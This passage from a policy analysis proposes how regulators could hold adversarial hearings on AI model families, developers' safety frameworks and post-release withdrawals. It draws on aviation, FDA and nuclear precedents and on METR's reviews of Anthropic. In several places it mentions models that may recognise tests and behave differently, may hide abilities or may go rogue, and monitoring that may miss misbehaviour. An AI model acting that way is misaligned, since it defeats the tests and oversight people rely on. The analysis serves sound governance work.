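### Aircraft variants and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have more experience with changed designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for manufacturing copies of it. Mark and Scher suggest this system as one model for approving AI. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft can usually apply to amend the existing type certificate. It needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole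 aircraft again.

The FAA's changed-product rule generally requires an amended aircraft design to meet the latest safety standards. The manufacturer can keep to older standards if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the new standard would add little safety or be impractical. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

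Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, a variant of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, so approving a variant still took just over five years. The FAA treated the changes as significant and applied newer standards to much of the aircraft, but it granted exceptions, including one from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts.

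The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty sensor readings activated it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

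Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX close to earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. The FAA group that decided on pilot training approved a lower level of training, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the group about how MCAS worked.

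An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA focused too narrowly on the changed parts of an aircraft, and recommended that the agency assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information.

Three of these problems could easily recur in AI. A developer would save time and money by calling a new model a variant. A feature that looks minor when the developer first describes it might grow during testing. Two changes that are harmless separately, such as better hacking skills and permission to run unattended, could be dangerous together.

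It is less clear that a hearing would have caught the fault in the MAX. The FAA gives outsiders no right to contest a type certificate, so no outsider could try. An intervenor with access to Boeing's documents might have noticed that MCAS had become more powerful and depended on one sensor. But it would first have had to think to ask about a system that Boeing presented as an extension of an existing one.

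### Approving future changes in advance

Medical regulators have a method designed for software that keeps learning. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices asks for three things:

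- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making it, which covers the training data, the retraining method, the tests and the scores the new version must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The company could retrain it to give fewer false alarms, if the plan covered that. It could not use the same plan to claim that the software predicted instability 15 minutes in advance, because that was a new use with different risks.

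An AI developer could ask a board at the first hearing to approve certain later changes, each to be followed by a fixed set of safety tests. Good candidates would be changes that make a model faster, cheaper or less likely to refuse harmless requests. Opponents could contest the tests before anyone knew the results, which would make it harder for the developer to choose tests that its new model happened to pass.

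A change plan is harder to write for a frontier model because, unlike a medical device, it has no stated purpose. The FDA can tell that prediction is a new use because it can compare it with the device's stated purpose. A developer that trains a model to write better code may unintentionally make it better at finding security flaws too. A change plan for AI would therefore need to limit the abilities a new version may gain as well as list the changes its developer may make.

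### What could define a family

A regulator could define a family by the models' shared origin, the computing power used to train them, their measured abilities or the strength of their safeguards.

**A shared base model** is the easiest to check, because the developer's training records show which models came from which training run. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a similar definition, treating everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This works for deciding who has legal duties, but it would be too generous as a test for skipping a hearing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and its restricted version, Mythos, as "the same underlying model", so this test would treat them alike despite their different safeguards.

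A regulator can know how much compute a model's training used before testing starts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. But a small amount of well-chosen training can add a dangerous skill, and a large amount may only make a model more pleasant to talk to. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) uses compute to decide which developers a law should cover, but the company expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time.

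**Measured capability** is closer to what matters, as long as the tests measure dangerous abilities, but a general index mixes these with many harmless ones. Scores also vary from run to run, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Any definition must include safeguards, as Fable and Mythos show. Safeguards are hard to score because a filter that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. A regulator can more easily check whether a developer has removed a safeguard or now allows a request it used to block.

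Two existing texts combine some of these criteria. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, lets them do less testing on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result. For each type of risk, the new model must then meet three conditions:

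- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in its tools or safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk.

Anthropic's framework proposes a test for when a developer must publish a new system card. The test covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developer must publish a card if a model going on general release is "materially more capable" in any of these areas than all of the developer's earlier models. It must also publish one if it releases the model with "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier model that was at least as capable.

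Both texts compare models one risk at a time, which would suit a hearing. If a new model is better at hacking but no better at biology, the board could hear evidence on hacking and leave its earlier findings on biology in place.

Anthropic's wording would leave two gaps if a legislature used it for hearings. It applies only to general release, so it would not cover a permissive version for selected customers. It also compares each model with the best one the developer has already released, so small gains can add up without a hearing. Suppose a rise of more than three points on a hacking test counts as material, and a developer releases six models that each gain 2.5 points. None of them triggers a hearing, although the last scores 15 points more than the model the board examined. Comparing each model with the last one that had a hearing would trigger hearings for the second, fourth and sixth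 releases.

The EU's approach is better on this point because it requires a fully assessed reference model. Under a workable rule for hearings, the board would start with a shared base model and compare each version, for each risk, with the last version it had examined for that risk. Any material increase in capability or weakening of safeguards would reopen the case on that risk.

### Sorting the releases of 2026

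Google's models show the limits of a general index. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Argon, and Neon only one point above Carbon. The nine-point rise is large enough that Google should have to show that Carbon is no more dangerous than Argon, though the rise alone does not prove that it is. A 45-day hearing starting on 28 October, when Google first opened Carbon to selected users, would have delayed general release by about a month, from 10 November to 12 December.

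Claude Fable 5.1 is a clearer case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model has the strongest hacking abilities of any Anthropic model so far. Anthropic kept the same safeguards for biology but began allowing users to search source code for vulnerabilities. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The release meets both parts of Anthropic's test for hacking, and the new estimate would justify examining loss of control.

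Fable 5.2 is harder to classify. Anthropic presents it as a faster, cheaper upgrade that is better at coding and reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of its system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the model moderately more capable than the last one. He agrees with Anthropic that it does not reach the company's next threshold for biological risk, though he wants to know what score would have. In one exercise, experts wrote reports with the model's help, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The graders still rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

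Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up research. He points to an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. This would make a good contention because it is specific, outside evidence supports it, and Anthropic has documents that could help settle it.

Applied to seven releases, the rule gives these results:

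| Release | Main change | Hearing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, after Opus 4.8 | Much more capable, including at hacking | Full |
| Mythos 5, alongside Fable 5 | Same model, weaker safeguards | Part of the Fable 5 hearing |
| Fable 5.1 | Better at hacking, one safeguard relaxed | Limited to hacking and loss of control |
| Fable 5.2 | Moderately more capable | Limited to automated research, if challenged |
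| Gemini 4 Carbon, after Argon | Nine index points | Full, unless tests show no added risk |
| Gemini 4 Neon, after Carbon | One index point, faster and cheaper | None |
| Neon for approved security teams | Weaker safeguards | Limited to hacking and access |

Seven separate 45-day hearings would take 315 days. If a limited hearing took 20 days, this list would need two full hearings and three limited ones, or 150 days. That cuts hearing time by about half, a useful saving but much less than holding one hearing per family would achieve. The regulator would save more time on product lines with many small updates, such as Google's Flash models.

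### Who decides that a model belongs

The EU code and Anthropic's framework both leave the first decision to the developer. Mowshowitz says that in practice Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, which he thinks is usually right. But a developer that would lose six weeks of sales by calling a change material has an obvious reason to call it minor, as Boeing did.

In a better system, the developer would file a short comparison with the last examined model, including all its results on agreed tests and a list of changed tools and safeguards. The regulator's staff would check it, and intervenors could then challenge the classification using only the opening steps of the 45-day calendar, which end on day 17. The developer could file during testing, so a minor update might not have to wait at all.

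The developer should have to prove that the model belongs to the family, since it has the evidence and is asking to skip a hearing. The penalty for a false comparison should outweigh the time the developer saved. The law could require the family's approval to be suspended, so that the developer would also have to defend its earlier models again.

A family hearing would also help opponents with little money, because they could concentrate on the first model instead of dividing their effort among a dozen releases. But an issue they lost or argued badly could stay settled for every later version.

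### When behaviour changes and the design does not

The main objection to family approval is that a model can start to behave differently while its basic design stays the same. A developer can retrain it, add tools, let it work for days without supervision, or have many copies work together, all without a new base model.

Safeguards can change even faster. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that the company replaced its safeguard on using the model to develop other frontier models within two days of release. Anthropic also says that it recently expanded the programmes that give organisations access to Mythos. More organisations can therefore use a more permissive model without any release for a regulator to notice.

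Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They recommend that every finding list what it assumes and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring.

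A family approval could follow the same principle by covering how the model is used as well as the model itself. It would identify the exact weights and list the permitted tools, the longest unsupervised task, the number of copies that may work together, the safeguards and the user groups. Anything outside those limits would need a new comparison. Developers would complain about the paperwork, but they could reduce it by asking for wider limits at the first hearing and testing the model at them.

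This answers the objection for changes the developer makes and controls. It works less well when customers build their own tools around a model, because the developer cannot list them all in advance. It does not work for published weights, which anyone can retrain. For those, the board would have to assess the model as if its safeguards were already gone and a competent opponent had spent some effort improving it.

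Strict issue finality would be a mistake here, because even an unchanged model may turn out to have abilities that nobody found before the hearing. Power companies need finality because they spend billions of dollars on a plant that may run for 60 years, and a reopened design question could ruin them. An AI developer that expects to replace its model within a year needs it much less. A family approval could expire after 12 months, and credible new evidence of a dangerous ability could reopen the affected findings sooner.

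## Hearings on a developer's safety framework

In a hearing on a developer's safety framework, opponents would contest the company's rules for testing and releasing models. These hearings would follow a fixed calendar, and the developer could release any model that met the rules without a separate hearing. This avoids most of the argument over which models belong to a family, which family approvals require someone to decide. The regulator's workload would depend on the number of developers, so faster releases would not add to it.

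The board would consider, for example, whether a developer tests for the right dangers, what test results would make it hold a model back, and whether its monitoring would catch a model misbehaving inside the company. The answers change more slowly than the models do.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample text applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier.

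They argue in part that a law that selects models by a technical property soon covers the wrong ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding. Regulators can update such thresholds, but some have more freedom to do so than others. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold, while California's current law requires only an annual reassessment.

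Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check. And a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability gives the developer a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. The company would also report big decisions in between, whether or not it called the result a new model. This would cover internal use, which a hearing on general release misses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already does something similar and covers an unreleased system called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

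Some writers compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does after it leaves the factory rarely makes it riskier. With banks, regulators watch the institution, because its products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail. A hosted AI model is more like a bank's product, since its safety depends on filters, monitoring and security that the developer runs every day.

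Bank supervision is a mixed precedent, because a regulator that knows a company well can still be slow to act against it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not gotten the bank to fix them in time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two other objections themselves. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay under the threshold. They think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and labour law, especially with so few companies to watch. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than the threshold, in which case entity-based regulation would miss much of the danger. They have no good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules.

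Anthropic proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development. This would cover some companies with modest research budgets, but not a small laboratory that publishes a dangerous model for free.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what a law should demand, from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's, and they do not propose hearings. But regular reports would give intervenors something to contest on a predictable date.

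### The core cooling hearing of 1972 and 1973

The closest nuclear precedent is a hearing on an emergency cooling standard for all American reactors of the common water-cooled type. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and fail. In the early 1970s nobody had tested such a system on a full-sized reactor, so the manufacturers and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, relied on computer models.

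In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's laboratory in Idaho simulated a pipe break in a small test rig. Most of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the heated core. The AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling systems in June 1971, and opponents of several reactors, helped by the Union of Concerned Scientists, began to challenge the criteria in separate licensing cases. To avoid repeating the argument at every plant, the AEC moved it into a single hearing, which opened in January 1972.

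The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could have written the rule after taking only written comments, but it allowed cross-examination. A coalition of about 60 citizens' groups faced the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers and a group of power companies. A panel ran the hearing, and the commissioners kept the decision for themselves.

The hearing took about 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. It also revealed disagreement among the government's own experts that the AEC's official position had barely reflected. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in June 1971 that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. Researchers from the AEC's laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho testified to similar doubts, and Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named colleagues who shared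 his.

The commissioners announced their decision at the end of December 1973, 23 months after the hearing opened. They lowered the limit on the temperature of the fuel tubes in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. They also limited oxidation to 17% of the metal's thickness and capped the amount of hydrogen the reaction could produce. To allow for uncertainty, companies had to assume that the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the accepted standard predicted. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the rule still relied too heavily on unproven computer models. In 1988, after years of further experiments, the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations.

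Twenty-three months is far too long for a hearing on one AI model, since Anthropic would release about 28 models in that time at its 2026 rate. But the AEC kept licensing reactors under the interim criteria during its 23-month hearing, so the length alone did not stop anyone from getting a license. The AEC then applied one decision to every plant of that type.

The harder problem for AI is that the standard might be out of date by the time it appeared. The fuel tubes behaved the same way in 1973 as in 1972, but a rule about monitoring AI agents might not suit the agents of two years later. An AI hearing would therefore have to be much shorter, and the regulator would have to repeat it.

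### Settling a question for every case

A regulator can settle a question for all cases and then exclude it from individual ones. The Supreme Court approved this in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful. An appeals court struck down the assumption, partly because it concealed the uncertainty. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the NRC could assess such effects once for all plants and that judges should be especially deferential to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science.

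The AEC held its 1973 hearing on the waste rule without cross-examination or compulsory disclosure, and the appeals court found that inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an earlier ruling in the same dispute, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedure than the law requires. A legislature that wanted AI framework hearings to resemble the core cooling hearing would therefore have to write cross-examination and compulsory disclosure into the statute.

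Critics usually complain that general findings shut out local facts. In the Pilgrim renewal case, Massachusetts wanted to argue that the plant's crowded pool of used fuel could catch fire. The NRC refused to hear the argument because it had already made a general finding about fuel pools. It told the state to petition for a change in the rule, and then denied the petition. Federal courts upheld the NRC on both points. A party can ask the NRC to waive a general rule because of special circumstances at one plant, but the NRC has rarely agreed.

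A mistake in a general finding also affects every case that relies on it. When a court rejected one of the NRC's general findings about waste, the ruling delayed Levy County's licence and every other final licence.

For AI, the equivalent of a local fact is a fact about one model. A board might find that a developer's filters are enough to stop people using its models to make biological weapons, and then a new model might help in ways the filters miss. Intervenors would need a workable right to raise that, with a lower bar than the NRC sets for a waiver. General findings would be safer for procedures, such as how long outside testers get with a model, than for predictions of how future models will behave.

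### What developers must write down

Several laws and proposals already require documents that an intervenor could contest. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that three US states have statutes on safety frameworks. California's and New York's are the best known.

| Law or proposal | What it asks of developers | Status in December 2026 |
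|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model | Voluntary code for meeting legal duties that began in August 2025 |
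| Anthropic's June proposal | Publish risk reports every six months and accept outside review | A company's proposal |
| Great American AI Act | Undergo audits | Draft, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Follow federal rules for frontier developers | Bill, not law |
| White House accord | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | Company pledges of 29 September 2026 |

SB 53's framework duties apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must review the framework every year, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

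ARI complains that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. In a hearing under a law like SB 53, an intervenor could argue that a framework omitted something the law requires, that the developer broke its own rules, or that it misled the public about them, but not that the rules were too weak. The core cooling hearing would have been of little use if it had covered only whether each manufacturer had published a cooling plan.

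ARI's criticism fits the American laws better than the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert. Neither the companies nor the panel has the right to a hearing against the developer before a neutral judge.

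Anthropic's June proposal would produce the most useful material for intervenors. Each developer would certify every year that it had followed its framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. It would also publish a report, at least every six months, on the risks that remained after its safeguards. The public would have to be able to follow most of the report's reasoning and reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with full access. An independent evaluator would see the full version, question the developer and publish a review. To stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

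Congress has not adopted any of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed.

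The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is easier to agree to because it is a set of pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge gives outsiders no right to see the results or object to the choice of evaluator.

The federal government is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, such a body would enforce its own rules, and appeals would go to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. If the law allowed intervenors to take part, they could contest the body's rules much as they would a company's framework. They would have good reason to, because developers would help write the rules that governed them.

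### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No outsider has yet contested an AI safety framework in an adversarial hearing. The closest equivalent is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's risk reports.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

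Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

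They could not settle whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose, which is hard to determine from a report the company wrote about itself. A board could have ordered Anthropic to produce its monitoring records and asked its engineers how often the system missed something.

The review came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report. The report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, and the company had released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 since then. METR's conclusion about the level of risk did not automatically extend to these newer models, though its criticism of the monitoring probably still applied unless Anthropic had improved the system.

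Another METR team had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. At 40 hours a week for each full-time position, the team's work comes to about 1,100 hours, a little over a third of what the NRC expects an applicant to spend on an average contested case.

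METR reviewed the risk report's section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A dispute over whether a company has crossed its own threshold would suit a hearing well, because the board could resolve it without deciding how dangerous AI is in general.

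The public cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own proposal that readers of a risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning. In a hearing, vetted intervenors could see the redacted evidence, and a judge could decide whether each redaction was necessary.

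METR's earlier reviews suggest that criticism can improve these reports. In the first, a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and went through several revisions with Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version when METR published its findings, 29 days after the report's date. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and again expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

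METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR (2026) has since said that assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing each model at release.

These reviews are voluntary, so METR sees only what the company agrees to show it. Anthropic now promises METR access similar to an employee's, which should give METR better evidence. Anthropic can withdraw that access, but a law could prevent it from doing so.

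### A hearing every six months

A legislature could attach a hearing to each six-monthly risk report. The developer would file the report together with its framework, and opponents could contest either. A calendar of 150 days would leave a month before the next report:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developer files the report and framework, marks every change, and opens its evidence to vetted parties |
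| 30 | Intervenors file contentions |
| 45 | Developer and agency staff answer |
| 55 | Board decides which contentions to admit |
| 80 | Parties finish disclosing relevant documents under oath |
| 95 | Parties file written testimony |
| 110 | Parties file rebuttals |
| 115–119 | Board questions witnesses |
| 150 | Board publishes its decision |
| 180 | Developer files its next report and shows what it has corrected |

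Intervenors would have 30 days to prepare contentions, compared with ten in the 45-day challenge, and the board would have a month to write its decision instead of six days. The parties would have 25 days for disclosure, so a dispute over a missing document would be less likely to disrupt the timetable. Small groups would still need funding, but they could plan for two hearings a year per developer instead of watching for every release.

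If this system applied to Anthropic's August report, contentions would be due on 13 September, witnesses would testify from 7 to 11 December, and the board would rule on 11 January 2027. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would all come out during the case, which would not delay their release. METR's two reviews would appear on days 67 and 83, in time for the testimony but too late for the contentions. The law would therefore have to ensure that the evaluator gets an early draft of the report or let intervenors add a contention based on the evaluator's review.

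The August report sets out its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. This makes it a convenient text to attack. Intervenors could have filed contentions such as these:

- Anthropic has not adequately supported its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, since it admits that they may recognise tests more often than it believes.
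- Its monitoring of internal use misses too much to support its claim that it would probably prevent serious harm.
- Its models have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.
- It has not justified the changes it made to its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

The board could decide the second and third mainly on records and test results. It could decide the first by concluding, as METR did, that the evidence does not support the company's confidence, without having to find that the models are dangerous.

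The developer's existing framework would stay in force while the board deliberated. If the board found a serious fault, it could order the developer to correct it by the next report. It could also suspend releases that depended on the faulty rule until the developer fixed it. Without some power of this kind, developers could ignore the board's decision.

The workload would be manageable. Each developer would have one open case for about five months out of six, so five to ten developers would need one panel each and have 10 to 20 hearings a year in total. Under the NRC's new rule, an average contested case should cost about $3.1 million, so the annual total would be $31 million to $62 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because many nuclear cases end before any witness appears, which lowers the average. By comparison, eight-month hearings on every model would require ten panels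 for Anthropic alone.

### Vague rules, changing rules and dangerous models

Safety frameworks contain a lot of judgement. Anthropic's August report describes dangers as "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", labels that would be hard to prove wrong. A hearing could push the developer to say what evidence would change those labels. The core cooling hearing turned a broad argument about whether emergency systems worked into limits on temperature and oxidation that engineers could calculate. An AI board might similarly set the share of planted misbehaviour that monitoring must catch, or the minimum time that outside evaluators must have with a model.

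AI has fewer settled measurements than metallurgy, so some of these numbers would be rough. The AEC handled uncertainty by requiring a safety margin, which the NRC relaxed once it had better evidence. An AI board could do the same. Even a rough public standard might be better than current practice, if ARI is right that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified.

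A developer can also rewrite its framework. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. Mowshowitz reports a public exchange between AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's main policy dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He added that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

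Some flexibility is reasonable, because a company may discover that an old threshold measures the wrong thing. But a developer that can loosen its rules just before they would stop a release is not bound by them. A law could let a developer tighten its framework immediately but require it to defend any loosening at the next hearing before the change took effect. For urgent changes, the board could use something like the 45-day calendar. The law would also have to specify which document is binding. Otherwise, a developer could publish an ambitious policy for customers and submit a weaker one to the regulator.

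A harder objection to answer is that a dangerous model can still pass under a sound framework. Tests miss problems, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. A company may also apply a good rule badly. In aviation, for example, the FAA had authorised Boeing to do much of the certification work on its own aircraft, and this did not prevent the failures in the approval of the 737 MAX.

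A legislature could reduce this danger by allowing a narrow challenge before each release. The framework hearing would settle which tests a developer must run and what results are acceptable. In the later challenge, intervenors could argue only that the developer had skipped a test, misread a result or missed a danger that the framework did not cover. The opening steps of the 45-day calendar would usually be enough for such a challenge, because the board would already have decided how to judge the evidence.

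A hearing on a developer's safety framework would not catch an ability that neither the developer nor its opponents had thought to test for. A hearing on a single model would probably miss it too, and would leave less time to look for it.

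## Review after release and orders to withdraw a model

Testing before release will miss some dangerous abilities, and outsiders may find them within days of the public getting access. A legislature could let developers release a model first and then give opponents a hearing on whether it may stay available. The model could stay on the market until the hearing is decided, so the developer would lose no sales while waiting, and short release cycles would no longer be a reason to object to a slow procedure.

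When a board reviews a model after release, delay exposes the public to risk instead of holding up the developer. If the board takes eight months to find the model unsafe, people live with the danger for eight months. A developer waiting for permission wants a quick decision, but one already selling its model has less reason to hurry.

The board would have better evidence after release, because it could examine how customers used the model and which safeguards outside researchers had broken. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. But judges may hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people have built into their work.

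### Licence amendments that take effect before a hearing

The NRC's procedure for amending reactor licences grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. The agency let the damaged plant release radioactive gas without first holding a hearing, and in 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that it should have held one. Congress changed the law in 1982 so that the NRC may put an amendment into effect immediately, even while a hearing request is pending, if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration". The NRC must still hold the hearing afterwards if a party asks, as the same court noted in a ruling summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Sholly v. NRC* (1983).

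Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) reprints a court decision that sets out the NRC's test. An amendment does not qualify if it would do any of these things:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the NRC has already evaluated
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident
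- significantly reduce a margin of safety

The case concerned the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Its owner wanted to increase storage in each of two pools from 270 used fuel assemblies to 1,324, using racks that were not fixed to the floor. The NRC approved the change on 30 May 1986, although two groups had asked for a hearing, and the company started work the next day. On 2 July the court stopped work on the second pool, and on 11 September it ruled that the NRC had broken its own regulations.

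The court reasoned that free-standing racks could hit each other or the walls in an earthquake, and that nobody had analysed such a collision for the original licences. The NRC had a technical answer, but the judges thought the objection was serious enough to deserve a hearing first. Congress had told the agency not to use the shortcut for "doubtful or borderline cases".

One judge dissented. He thought his colleagues were second-guessing engineers, and he pointed out that waiting would also do some lasting harm. The company would have to put used fuel into the pool in the meantime, so workers would later have to install the racks underwater and near radioactive material.

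The three conditions would suit AI quite well. They resemble the EU code's test for a "similarly safe" model. A model that meets all three could go on sale at once, and the regulator could hear any objections later. Gemini 4 Neon would probably qualify as an update to Carbon. Claude Fable 5 would not, because it was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

Diablo Canyon also shows why it matters who applies the test. The company began work one day after the NRC's staff decided in its favour, but the court took 33 days to stop part of the work and 104 to rule. A developer could release a model and its successor in that time, so an AI law would need a judge or board that could review the classification within days.

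### Petitions to suspend a licence

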